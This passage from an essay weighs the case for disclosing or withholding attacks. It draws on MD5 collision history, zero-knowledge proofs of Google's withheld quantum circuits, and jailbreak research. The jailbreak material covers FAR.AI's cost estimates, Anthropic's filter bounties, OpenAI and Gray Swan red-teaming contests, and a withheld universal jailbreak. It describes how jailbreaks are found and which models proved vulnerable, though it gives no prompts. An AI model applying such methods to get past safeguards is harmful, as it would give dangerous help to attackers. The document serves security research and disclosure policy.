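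They wrote that they were relying on SHA-3's resistance to preimage attacks. That resistance keeps the contents secret, but it doesn't stop a cheat from preparing two documents with the same hash and later revealing either one. Preventing this requires collision resistance, which SHA-3 is also believed to have.

In *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections*, Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger (2007) announced a year in advance that they had used a PlayStation 3 to predict the result, and published the MD5 hash of their prediction, supposedly to avoid influencing voters. They had actually prepared several documents with the same hash, each naming a different winner. Kelsey and Kohno (2006) had already described an attack in which the cheat doesn't need to know the possible outcomes beforehand. In their example, a fictional Nostradamus publishes an MD5 hash in a newspaper, claims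 that it covers the future closing prices of stocks, and writes a matching document after the prices are known.

A strong hash function does not stop someone from making many commitments and opening only the ones that turn out well. A public list of every commitment makes this easier to notice. Anthropic (2026) keeps such a list on its vulnerability disclosure dashboard, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November. If the company withdraws a commitment, it leaves the hash on the list and marks it as withdrawn. The dates are less useful as evidence because Anthropic takes them from its own records, and a date can be earlier than the day it computed or listed the hash. To prove when a hash became public, an outsider would need a copy of the page from that time.

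### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can establish that a secret has some property without revealing the secret. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains the idea with a program that adds two secret numbers. Someone runs the program and publishes the answer, 5, with a proof that the program ran correctly. Anyone can verify the proof, but nobody learns whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

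Google Quantum AI used this technique in March 2026 for an attack it was withholding. A large enough quantum computer could break elliptic curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and much else. No such computer exists yet. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, estimated that the attack would need fewer than half a million physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer's memory, almost 20 times fewer than earlier estimates. The group had previously published such work in full, but now thought that detailed designs might help attackers. It also worried that a claim without evidence could do damage, since cryptocurrencies depend on public confidence.

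The secret was a pair of circuits, which are lists of operations for a quantum computer. One used fewer qubits and the other used fewer Toffoli gates, which largely determine how long the attack takes. Both circuits add two points on an elliptic curve, the step that requires the most computation in the attack. An ordinary computer can simulate this step, so the group could test the circuits without a quantum computer.

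Babbush and colleagues wrote a checking program that takes a circuit as its secret input and outputs the circuit's hash, which serves as a commitment. The program uses the circuit's bytes to generate 9,024 test inputs and simulates the circuit on each one. It also counts the qubits and gates, and stops with an error if any answer is wrong or either count exceeds its limit. For each circuit, the group published the hash and a proof that the program had finished without an error on a circuit with that hash.

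A circuit that gave wrong answers on more than 1% of inputs would pass all the tests with a probability of at most 0.99^9024, or about 2^-130. The probability has to be this small because altering the circuit generates new tests, so a cheat could keep altering a bad circuit until one version passed. This is the same problem as the reader with ten useless phrasings, but here the cheat could make billions of attempts and still have no realistic chance.

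The proof covers point addition and not the complete attack. Babbush and colleagues calculated the total from a formula that anyone can check. If one addition takes A Toffoli gates, the attack takes

(A + 3 × 2^16) × 28

gates, because it repeats the addition 28 times and looks up values in tables each time. For the two circuits this gives about 81 million and 64 million gates, within the 90 million and 70 million that the group announced.

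The group acknowledged that the proof revealed two techniques it had used, but said other researchers already used both. In the accompanying announcement, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) urged other research teams to disclose such attacks in the same way.

On 17 April Trail of Bits, a security company, published a forged proof that it had a better quantum circuit than Google's. Its researchers had exploited bugs in Google's checking program that made it miscount the resource-intensive gates and accept operations that a quantum computer cannot perform. Google's original verification software accepted the forgery.

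| Point addition | Qubits | Toffoli gates | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million | 17 million |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | 17 million |
| Trail of Bits, forged | 1,164 | 0 | 8.3 million |

Google corrected the program, and Trail of Bits wrote that the scientific claims were unaffected. Before the correction, however, a valid proof did not guarantee that a real circuit existed. Trail of Bits concluded that zero-knowledge proofs move trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and cryptographers. As in 2004, outsiders found the mistake because they had something to check. Trail of Bits said it could find the bugs only because Google had published its simulator and instructions for producing proofs.

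A similar proof for a jailbreak would be much harder to make. The finder has the input, but on a hosted system only the developer has the model, so neither could produce the proof without the other's cooperation. The proof would also have to cover far more computation. Google's proof covered several billion steps. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each word does roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations to write it, and a useful answer may run to hundreds of words. Specialised techniques could reduce the computation needed for a proof.

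The judge is the hardest part to replace. Google's program could compare each result with the correct sum, but no program can reliably decide whether a long answer about a dangerous subject is accurate and useful to a criminal. If a second AI model graded the answer, the proof would show only that the grader had approved it. A dishonest finder could look for an input that fools the grader, much as Trail of Bits fooled the simulator. Zero-knowledge proofs are better suited to narrow claims about open-weight models, such as the claim that some secret input makes a particular model output a particular forbidden name.

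Even a sound proof may do little to protect a secret. An outside researcher published similar circuits about two months later. Gidney (2026), who had helped write the Google paper, then wrote in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that such proofs were not "the right strategy moving forward". One of his objections is that people who might use force to get the method learn exactly whom to threaten. This applies to any convincing announcement of a secret attack, including a jailbreak.

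### Demonstrations to a trusted tester

A trusted tester can do much of what a proof cannot. The tester chooses the requests on the spot, watches the jailbreak being used, judges the answers privately and announces the result. The finder doesn't know the requests in advance, so preparing fake answers or selecting easy cases is harder.

The result also depends on whose computer the finder and tester use. If they use the finder's, the tester cannot be sure which model is answering, since a dishonest finder could build a copy of the chatbot's web page and connect it to a model without safeguards. If they use the tester's, the finder has to enter the jailbreak there, and the tester may learn it. In either case, the developer of a hosted system may be able to read the jailbreak in its records, so a finder who wants to keep it from the developer cannot safely demonstrate it on that system.

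Anthropic's evidence that its models found real software flaws comes more from outside testers than from its hashes. By 2 November 2026, according to Anthropic, six security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the models' findings and confirmed 6,009 (94%) as real. The firms reproduce each flaw, which is much stronger evidence than a commitment. But Anthropic engaged the firms, and it acknowledges that a firm may have classified some findings wrongly. It also reported 3,225 findings directly to maintainers without this independent check.

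Repairs are even better evidence, because maintainers have little reason to fix flaws that do not exist. Maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported, about one in eight. This is a minimum for the number of real flaws, since repairs take time. Jailbreaks leave less evidence of this kind, because a developer can change its safeguards without announcing it, and outsiders may not know which jailbreak prompted the change.

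Testers may also disagree about how serious a flaw is. Carlini and colleagues compared their model's severity ratings with those of expert contractors on 198 reports. The experts gave the same rating as the model in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%. People who test jailbreaks could publish a similar figure by having two experts grade the same answers independently. Readers would then know how much a reported success rate depends on who did the grading.

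### Harmless stand-ins

A finder can avoid producing dangerous answers by testing requests that the safeguards block even though the answers are harmless. For example, a publisher's chatbot might refuse to name the murderer in a century-old novel whose ending is widely published. If the jailbreak makes it give the name, the answer reveals no secret and anyone can check it.

Such a test is useful only if the safeguards protect the stand-in as strictly as the real secret. If the publisher has added a stronger filter for this year's bestsellers, extracting the old novel's ending is weak evidence that the same attack would reveal theirs. The chatbot may also have learned the old ending from many other books but nothing about the new ones. A developer could make a better stand-in by teaching its model a made-up fact and protecting that fact with the same safeguards as dangerous information. Outsiders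 would then have a safe target, but they would have to trust the developer that the protection was the same.

Carlini and colleagues used attacks on known flaws as stand-ins for the attacks they were withholding. They gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 such flaws in the Linux operating system, and it selected 40 that looked exploitable. It wrote a working attack in more than half of its attempts. The team described two of these attacks in detail, both based on flaws that maintainers had patched more than a year earlier.

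These examples show publicly what the model could do with old flaws. They are weaker evidence of what it could do with new ones, because its training data might have included descriptions of the old flaws. Carlini and colleagues admitted this was conceivable, and in a few cases the model referred to published explanations of how to exploit a flaw. The researchers thought memory did not explain the results, because the model had written equally sophisticated attacks on previously unknown flaws. But they were withholding those attacks, so readers could not make the comparison.

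Combining these methods would support a jailbreak claim better than using any one of them. The reader with the detective-novel jailbreak could write it down, together with the rule for counting successes, and publish a hash of the document. The tester would confirm that the document matched the hash and contained the jailbreak under test, since the reader could otherwise demonstrate one jailbreak and publish the hash of another. The tester would then choose 40 novels at random, old and new, try each ten times with the jailbreak and ten times without, and publish the counts but not the names. After the publisher had repaired the chatbot, the reader could release the document. Until then, everyone else would have to rely on the tester's honesty and judgement, whereas anyone with an MD5 program could check Xie and Feng's messages for themselves.

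## How long a withheld method stays secret

Stevens took thirteen months to answer Xie and Feng with an attack of his own. Such a delay is likely to be short if many people have the necessary skill, they can learn from the announcement where to look, and the search takes little work. Of two other attacks on MD5, cryptographers matched one within seven months of its announcement, while the other stayed hidden for more than two years because its makers never announced it.

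### From a supercomputer to a notebook

When Wang presented her team's collisions in August 2004, she explained little about how the team had made them. According to Black, Cochran and Highland in *A Study of the MD5 Attacks*, her short talk contained a general overview, the exact differences between the colliding messages, a few examples and some estimates of the computation.

The differences gave other cryptographers a place to start. On 18 August Rose answered complaints that the team had explained nothing. He wrote that anyone who tried random pairs of messages with those differences should eventually find a collision. An hour and a half later he called this "overly simplistic", because a searcher had to settle the first block before starting on the second.

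His correction makes an enormous difference to the amount of work. Black and colleagues put the team's own search at about 2^37 MD5 calls for the first block and 2^30 for the second. If the blocks are found one after the other, the total is barely more than 2^37. If both blocks must succeed on the same try, the figures multiply to 2^67, which is eight times the work of a blind search. So the published differences narrowed the search, but a good deal of the attack lay in how to carry it out.

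Philip Hawkes, Michael Paddon and Rose then worked out many of the conditions that the colliding messages had to satisfy. On 8 March 2005, Klima (2005) announced a working attack in *Finding MD5 Collisions*. His first complete collision had taken eight hours on a notebook computer. Wang's team had needed about an hour to find a first block on an IBM supercomputer. Klima found first blocks 1,000 to 2,000 times faster than they did, but second blocks 2 to 80 times slower. He concluded that his method probably differed from theirs in both parts.

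Wang's team disclosed its method at almost the same time. On 13 March, the blogger iang (2005) reported in *How to Break MD5 and Other Hash Functions* that Wang and her colleague Hongbo Yu had released a draft explaining the attack. A reader replied that Klima had now published a collision without the method, as Wang's team had done in 2004.

A full explanation took much longer. Black and colleagues complained that even the published papers left out key details, and they called their own account of how the team had chosen its differences "pure speculation and guesswork". As late as September 2007, *Further Musings on the Wang et al. MD5 Collision* (Hirshman, 2007) corrected the analysis by Hawkes, Paddon and Rose, which had overestimated the computation by a factor of about two and included a case that did not work. But an attacker does not need a full explanation, and Klima had a working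 attack two and a half years before those corrections.

Progress was rapid once methods and code were public. Slashdot's *MD5 Collision Source Code Released* (2005) announced a free program by Patrick Stach in November. The following March, de Weger (2006) announced another, by his student Stevens, in *MD5 collisions in one minute*.

| Date | Who | Computer | Time for a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
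| August 2004 | Wang and colleagues | IBM supercomputer | about an hour |
| March 2005 | Klima | notebook | 8 hours |
| November 2005 | Stach | desktop PC | 45 minutes |
| March 2006 | Stevens | PC | about a minute |

Stach's processor ran at the same clock speed as Klima's, so better methods probably account for most of the improvement between their attacks. If Wang's team had kept its method secret for another year, these improvements might have come later too. Secrecy therefore delays both the first copy of an attack and the later versions that run on ordinary computers.

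Withholding the method did not delay every use of the 2004 result. Kaminsky's *MD5 To Be Considered Harmful Someday*, published in December 2004, came with a tool that demonstrated attacks using only the published messages.

### The collision in Flame

Withholding a method does not stop attackers who have already found their own. Flame, espionage malware that spread as a fake Windows update, relied on a chosen-prefix collision. Security companies and Iran's computer emergency team exposed the malware in May 2012. Stevens at first assumed that its makers had used his team's attack, whose code had been public since June 2009. According to CWI, the Dutch research institute where he worked, they had used their own variant, which no outside researcher had seen.

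CWI dated Flame's collision to February 2010 and thought it reasonable to assume that work on the variant had begun before June 2009. If so, Flame's makers kept the variant secret for about three years. They succeeded partly because, unlike Wang's team and Xie and Feng, they had not told rivals that an attack existed or shown them a result, so nobody was looking for it.

eWeek's *Flame Malware's Forged Certificate Suggests Nation-State Effort* quotes Roel Schouwenberg of the security company Kaspersky, who thought that "only very few people in the world" could build such an attack. Network Computing reported that the cryptographer Matt Blaze could think of no other case outside espionage and war in which attackers had used unpublished cryptanalysis. That is weak evidence that secret methods are rare, because a method that nobody uses leaves no trace, and Blaze himself expected intelligence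 agencies to be very reluctant to put a new technique into malware, where others might find it.

Flame's makers revealed much of their method by using it. Only one of the two colliding certificates ever turned up, but Stevens had written a program that reconstructs the colliding part of a missing file from its counterpart in the surviving file, and he used it to recover the other half of the collision. Fillinger and Stevens then worked out most of the attack from this single example in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*. They estimated that it had taken about 2^49.3 MD5 calls, or 40,000 hours on one processor core. The attack Stevens's team published would have taken about 2^44.55 calls, roughly 27 times fewer.

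Flame's makers had therefore kept secret a method that was worse than the public one. Fillinger and Stevens found signs of considerable expertise but not of superior techniques, and pointed out that the makers could have used Stevens's free programs instead. A government could still afford the computation. Alexander Sotirov, who had helped forge the 2008 certificate, estimated that it would have cost $200,000 in rented computing (Goodin, 2012, *Flame's crypto attack may have needed $200,000 worth of compute power*).

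A jailbreak reveals more of its method than a collision does, because the developer of a hosted model may find the whole method in its records. Even then, the method remains secret from the public. But someone who uses a jailbreak on a private copy of an open-weight model leaves the developer no record.

### A universal jailbreak for $58

In July 2026, FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which directly estimates the cost of searching for jailbreaks in four leading models of the time. This is the research behind the tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks that Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention, and Gleave heads FAR.AI.

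The team took known jailbreaks apart and wrote software that recombined the pieces into new attacks. It counted an attack as universal in a subject area, such as chemical weapons or hacking, if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in that area. The technical report *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes 1,000 attacks that the software assembled at random and 500 that it assembled with guidance from experts, across five areas. The team used the random attacks to calculate how much an attacker would have to spend, on average, to find one universal jailbreak.

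Finding an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every area cost $58, and finding one for hacking alone cost $24. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the cost was under $300. The team found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way, if one existed, would probably cost more than $14,000. Some of the successful attacks used pieces that anyone could find in about fifteen minutes with a search engine.

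A test in which every attack fails can only put an upper limit on the success rate. If 0.3% of random attacks worked, 1,000 of them would all fail about 5% of the time. After 1,000 failures, it is therefore reasonable to think the true rate is below 0.3%, but it could be anywhere from just below that to zero.

FAR.AI's prices assume that the attacker already has its software, so they don't include the skill and time needed to write it. For someone without that skill and time, jailbreaking even Grok 4.5 would have cost more than $58. The prices may be too high for an expert, because expert guidance produced about ten times as many universal jailbreaks on some models. FAR.AI also deliberately left some attacks out of the test.

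The prices are still a useful measure of what secrecy protects. In July 2026, publishing one more universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 would have saved a competent attacker about $58, while publishing one for Claude Fable 5 might have saved more than $14,000.

Skilled testers had more success with GPT-5.6 Sol than FAR.AI did. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company spent more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. Britain's AI Security Institute still found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before the release, some of them within hours, according to the summary of the system card in the security company Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*. The jailbreaks kept working through long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing programs to exploit them, and did not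 appear to make the model less capable. OpenAI reproduced the attacks the institute reported and took measures against them.

The institute had a similar result with the previous model, GPT-5.5. The Decoder reported that the institute's testers needed six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version.

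These findings do not contradict FAR.AI's. FAR.AI's software combined public pieces at random, while the institute's testers could study each refusal and adapt, and they worked on versions that OpenAI later improved. But six hours of a specialist's time costs far less than $14,000, so that figure is a poor guide to what a skilled team would have to spend. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a later universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks out of GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that there were still universal jailbreaks to find by August.

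### 1,700 hours without a universal jailbreak

The best evidence that developers can make the search much harder comes from Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes several generations of the company's filters, which are meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The older filters checked the user's question and the model's answer separately. The newer ones check the answer together with the question, which makes it harder to disguise either.

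To test them, the team offered rewards to people who could get answers to eight dangerous questions with a single strategy. Other AI models graded the answers against a checklist. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many points as an answer from a model without safeguards. A strategy that succeeded on more than five questions counted as a serious break, and one that succeeded on all eight counted as a universal break.

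| Filters | Attempts | Serious breaks | Attempts per serious break | Universal breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, separate | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| Newer, combined | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Combined, in two stages to save computation | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | none |

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the combined filter is much stronger than the older ones. The numbers support this, but they are small. If the first two systems had been equally hard to break per attempt, the newer of the two would have had two or fewer of the 15 serious breaks about a quarter of the time.

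The final system adds a check on the model's internal activity while it writes. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on this system without finding a universal jailbreak, and it had the lowest rate of serious breaks of all the systems.

If successes came at a steady rate, 1,700 hours without one would suggest that a universal jailbreak takes at least 567 hours of work on average, by the same calculation as for FAR.AI's 1,000 attacks. The 27 hours for the older filters include only the time of people who succeeded, so the two figures are not directly comparable. A hundred hours of testing by people who lack the skill may also be worth less than one hour by somebody who has it.

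No one in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage filters either, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final system may be stronger, but 1,700 hours of testing by one group cannot rule out that a different group would break it.

How long a withheld jailbreak stays secret depends as much on how many people are looking for a replacement as on how hard one is to find. If five criminals with the testers' skills each spend eight hours a week looking, they will find one on the first day if it takes six hours of work, as with GPT-5.5, and in two and a half weeks if it takes 100 hours. If it takes 567 hours, they will need about 14 weeks, which may give the developer time for a repair. But if a hundred such groups search at once and share what they find, one of them will probably complete even a 567-hour search within a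 day or two.

As safeguards improve, people who find a jailbreak have more reason to withhold the method. If expert attackers can develop a replacement in an afternoon, secrecy mostly stops people who would copy a jailbreak but never develop one. There may be many such people. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and plan attacks. If a replacement takes months to develop, secrecy also delays experts.

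### A jailbreak withheld since 2025

Barton-Cooper faced this decision personally. In September 2025, Barton-Cooper was working on software for monitoring AI systems and planned to publish the code. One prompt in the code turned out to need only small changes to become a universal jailbreak. Making it work reliably on one model took two to three hours, and within about three days Barton-Cooper had confirmed that it worked on three of four leading models.

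In 2026 Barton-Cooper published test results and a general description of the jailbreak, but not the prompt. The test covered 179 forbidden requests and 23 models from seven developers. On the nine most vulnerable models, the jailbreak got full answers to between 84% and 100% of the requests. It got no full answers from three recent Anthropic models. An AI model graded the answers. A biologist who reviewed some of them judged that they contained extensive detail a malicious person could act on, although some of the instructions were incomplete or wrong.

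Barton-Cooper gave several reasons for publishing this much. Every technique in the jailbreak was already public, so a general description would teach attackers little. Developers and the public would learn which models were vulnerable. Barton-Cooper had been reporting the jailbreak to the affected developers since September 2025, where there was a way to do so. The prompt itself was the main danger, because anyone could reuse it by inserting a harmful request. Affected developers and government AI safety institutes could apply for a fuller version.

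Barton-Cooper had good reason to be unsure about the decision, because attackers can also use a list of the most vulnerable models to choose which ones to try first. Meanwhile, other people had made the prompt less of a secret. Not long after Barton-Cooper's discovery, a jailbreaker known as Pliny published a prompt that used similar techniques, apparently without knowing of the discovery. FAR.AI started from public pieces and found hundreds more prompts that had the same effect.

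Withholding this prompt therefore does little to stop a skilled attacker, and it protects nobody on the recent Anthropic models, where the prompt does not work. Withholding it mainly keeps a ready-made tool from people who would not build their own. That seems reason enough, since publishing the exact wording would have added little to the warning.

It is less clear when the secrecy should end. Some developers have fixed the flaw, while others have kept releasing vulnerable models. Several of the most vulnerable models have open weights, so copies of them will stay vulnerable whatever their developers do.

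### When publication helps attackers more

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe set out a general way to assess whether publishing AI research that someone could misuse leads to more harm or less.

Their answer depends on how much attackers and defenders each gain from publication. Attackers gain little if they already have the knowledge, would soon get it anyway, or can't apply it. Defenders gain more if publication leads more people to work on a solution, and if an effective solution exists and can reach everyone who needs it at a reasonable cost.

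For ordinary software, these conditions often favour publication, because a company can send a fix to millions of computers. Shevlane and Dafoe argued that researchers cannot assume the same of AI. Some AI research makes it easier to deceive people, for example, and no company can send out a fix for people's trust in a forged voice on the telephone. They therefore advised AI researchers against simply adopting computer security's disclosure practices.

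By this reasoning, Xie and Feng could have published their method in 2010 without helping attackers much, since attackers already had better tools. Similarly, if anyone can break a model for $58, a competent attacker gains little from one more jailbreak, though someone who can only copy published attacks may gain a lot. The case for secrecy is strongest for a rare jailbreak of a well-defended model. Withholding it would keep it from attackers for some time, and a private report would let the developer start on a repair.

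One company controls a hosted model and can change it for every user at once, so a jailbreak of it is in some ways more like a software flaw than like the research that most worried Shevlane and Dafoe. FAR.AI argues that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack that already has defences. If so, some developers lack the will to repair their models more than the means, and public pressure may help. Naming the weak models, as FAR.AI and Barton-Cooper did, creates some of that pressure without releasing a working jailbreak.

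The framework is hard to apply because it depends on what attackers already know, which defenders can rarely find out. In 2009, Flame's makers probably had their own collision method, but no one outside the project could have known that. A researcher who misjudges what attackers know will either overestimate what secrecy achieves or publish too freely.

Defenders' uses of published work are also hard to foresee. Ronald Cramer, who headed the research group at CWI, said the group could not have developed the program that analysed Flame's collision without its earlier research on cryptography. That research included better attacks on MD5. Someone weighing each attack separately could easily have missed this benefit, which came years later and against an unpublished method.

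But the same research shows how publication can go wrong. Stevens's team released its code in June 2009 because it believed that certificate issuers had stopped signing with MD5. Microsoft had overlooked one of its licensing services, which still signed with it. CWI later acknowledged that from then on, any knowledgeable attacker could have used the code to obtain a certificate that Windows would accept as Microsoft's.

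## Prizes for independent attacks

Xie and Feng already had a way of making single-block collisions when they offered US$10,000 to anyone else who found a different one. A second attack could show that theirs was not the only one, but they had no system of their own that it could help them repair. They also had no control over who received the result, and Stevens published his attack with its code. Most prizes for attacks have a different purpose, and who should receive the result depends on that purpose.

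### An earlier prize for MD5

On 1 March 2004, Jean-Luc Cooke's company CertainKey Cryptosystems launched MD5CRK, a project to show that MD5 was insecure. Volunteers lent their computers to a brute-force search for a collision. The search repeatedly fed MD5's output back in as input and, to save storage, kept only the hashes that began with 32 zero bits, about one in four billion. CertainKey also offered C$10,000 for a collision.

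The volunteers had not found a collision when the project closed on 24 August, a week after Wang's team corrected its paper. In February 2005, *CertainKey To Pay $10,000 For MD5 Collision*, a Slashdot notice by jlcooke, announced that the prize would go to Xuejia Lai, Xiaoyun Wang and Hongbo Yu. Dengguo Feng, the fourth author of the 2004 paper, later set the 2010 challenge with Xie. Accounts differ on whether Feng shared the prize, but Feng had at least seen close colleagues win a similar sum for an MD5 collision six years before offering US$10,000 for one.

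CertainKey wanted to persuade people that MD5 was broken, and a single collision was enough for that, so it made sense to pay only the first finder and to accept any method. The company didn't need to know the method, since anyone could check the collision, and it announced the award about a month before Wang and Yu released a draft explaining their attack. The prize may not have influenced them, since their paper also reported collisions in three other hash functions, for which CertainKey had offered nothing.

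MD5 collisions were well known by 2010. A prize for a second single-block attack could only add to what cryptographers knew about how such attacks work. That knowledge is reasonable to pay for, but it is mainly of interest to cryptographers.

### Anthropic's two rounds

In an AI bounty programme, the company whose model is being tested usually sets the task, pays the winner and receives the attack. It wants to fix flaws in its safeguards before somebody else exploits them, so it has a reason to pay even for findings that the public never sees.

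Anthropic first held a closed round, in which it gave invited testers a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by prototype filters, and ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single jailbreak that produced detailed answers to all ten. The 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the task over two months, by Anthropic's estimate, and none succeeded. But the prototype was not ready for customers, because it refused too many harmless questions and took a lot of computing power to run.

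For the second round, Anthropic put an improved version on a public website from 3 to 10 February 2025 and let anyone attack it. This time there were eight questions, all about chemical weapons. The company offered no money at first, but on the third day it promised $10,000 to the first person to get answers to all eight, and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic counted 339 participants, about 3,700 hours of work and more than 300,000 exchanges with the chatbot. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, working as a team, won the prize for a universal jailbreak, and Valen Tagliabue won the prize for finishing first. Anthropic classed a third jailbreak as borderline universal, partly because it needed significant changes for some of the questions. It also paid the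 two entrants who had missed the prizes, which raised the total from $30,000 to $55,000.

That comes to about $15 per hour of testing, which is cheap for skilled work. All four successes came after the offer of money, but also after several days of practice, so it's hard to say how much the money mattered.

Anthropic named the winners and described their strategies in general terms, but did not publish the jailbreaks. HackerOne, the bounty platform that worked with Anthropic on the event, adds in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* that the entries pointed to parts of the defences that Anthropic needed to re-examine. The public learned that the filters could fail and roughly how much effort it took, without seeing the details available to Anthropic.

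In May 2025 Anthropic again limited its bounty programme to invited testers, saying this would let it give them timely feedback. It offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of filters it had not yet released (Anthropic, 2025, *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). After that round ended on 18 May, it moved the participants to a new programme for its next model, Claude Opus 4.

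### OpenAI's confidential rounds

OpenAI's biology bounties have all required an application or an invitation. In July 2025, *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got answers to ten questions on biology and chemistry from ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that carries out tasks on a computer. It also offered $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several different jailbreaks. In September, *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered the same sums for GPT-5 and required that the winning jailbreak not trigger moderation.

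OpenAI required applicants to describe their experience and submit a 150-word plan. Those it accepted signed a non-disclosure agreement covering every prompt, answer, finding and message.

For the next model, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) shortened the test to five questions. In April 2026 it again offered $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak for them, under the same secrecy terms. On 9 July, OpenAI announced in *OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) that this would become a permanent private programme. It doubled the reward to $50,000 and added GPT-5.6, which became the only model in scope after 27 July.

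No published results are known for any of these rounds, so outsiders can't tell how many people took part or whether anyone won. OpenAI may have doubled the reward because nobody had claimed the old one, or because somebody had and the company wanted more such reports.

Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that an exceptional critical finding in OpenAI's ordinary security programme can now earn more than three times the reward for a biology jailbreak. These are maximum payments for different kinds of work, and a rare flaw that exposed every customer's data might well justify the larger sum. But a tester skilled at both has some reason to look for conventional security flaws first.

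### A contest with 62,000 successful attacks

The Gray Swan Agent Red-Teaming Challenge was much larger. Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, ran it from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with sponsorship from Britain's AI Security Institute and developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Entrants attacked AI agents, which can answer questions and also use tools such as databases and payment systems, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by researchers at Gray Swan, the institute and elsewhere.

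The organisers wrote 44 scenarios with simulated tools. In one, the agent was a medical clerk, and entrants had to make it reveal another patient's records. The patients were fictional. The agents ran on 22 models, some not yet released, and the organisers concealed which model was which.

They divided $171,800 among entrants according to several rankings, which rewarded the number of successful attacks, speed and being the first to break a target. AI systems judged each attempt, and entrants could appeal to human experts. The British institute and its American counterpart coordinated the judging, so the developers had less influence over what counted as a success than they have in their own programmes.

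Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 of them succeeded. The prize money came to less than $3 per successful attempt. Entrants repeatedly got every model to break its rules. There were far fewer than 62,000 different attacks, because many entries could be reused on other targets with minimal changes. The organisers selected 4,700 good examples to test other models. They planned to release test cases but keep the leaderboard private, partly to prevent misuse.

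Attacks that beat a strong model tended to beat weaker ones too, and some beat models that had not been in the contest. One attack, with only the request changed, succeeded on 58% of the targets when the agent ran on an older Google model and on 33% when it ran on models from two other companies. A company that pays for attacks on its own product may therefore be paying for attacks that also work on its competitors' products.

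| Prize | Who could enter | Target | Money | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CertainKey, 2004 | anyone | MD5 | C$10,000 | Wang's team won |
| Xie and Feng, 2010 | anyone | MD5 | US$10,000 | a public answer, no known payment |
| Anthropic, closed round | invited testers | prototype filters | up to $15,000 | no universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | anyone | demonstration copy | $30,000 offered, $55,000 paid | one universal jailbreak |
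| Gray Swan, March 2025 | anyone | agents with simulated tools | $171,800 | 62,000 successful attacks |
| OpenAI biology bounties, 2025–2026 | vetted testers | released models | $25,000, later $50,000 | none published |

### Choosing the rules

A prize for the first finder is simple to run and encourages people to hurry, but it gives the second finder little reason to report a jailbreak that may need a different repair. Anthropic reduced this problem in 2025 by paying the extra entrants, though those entrants could not have counted on being paid.

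Paying for every distinct finding solves that problem, but someone then has to decide which findings are distinct. For conventional flaws, Anthropic pays only for the first report of a duplicate, and pays once for several flaws with the same underlying cause. Programmers can often settle such cases by finding the faulty code. Jailbreaks have no faulty code to compare, and how similar two of them look may not show whether they exploit the same weakness or need separate repairs. Xie and Feng had a similar difficulty when they complained that Stevens's attack was not "completely new".

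Open entry brings in people whom a selection committee might not have chosen. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the best performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. But vetting makes it easier to share dangerous material and enforce secrecy. Gray Swan uses both approaches. Anyone can attack the models on its public platform, which all have safeguards, while vetted testers under non-disclosure agreements sometimes work on models without safeguards.

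Secrecy has drawbacks for the tester as well as the public. A researcher who signs OpenAI's agreement gives up the chance to publish, which may matter more to an academic than a small chance of $50,000. By contrast, Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Anthropic's programme for jailbreaks that unlock help with hacking pays nothing and requires no such agreement, and that finders may publish once they have coordinated the timing with the company.

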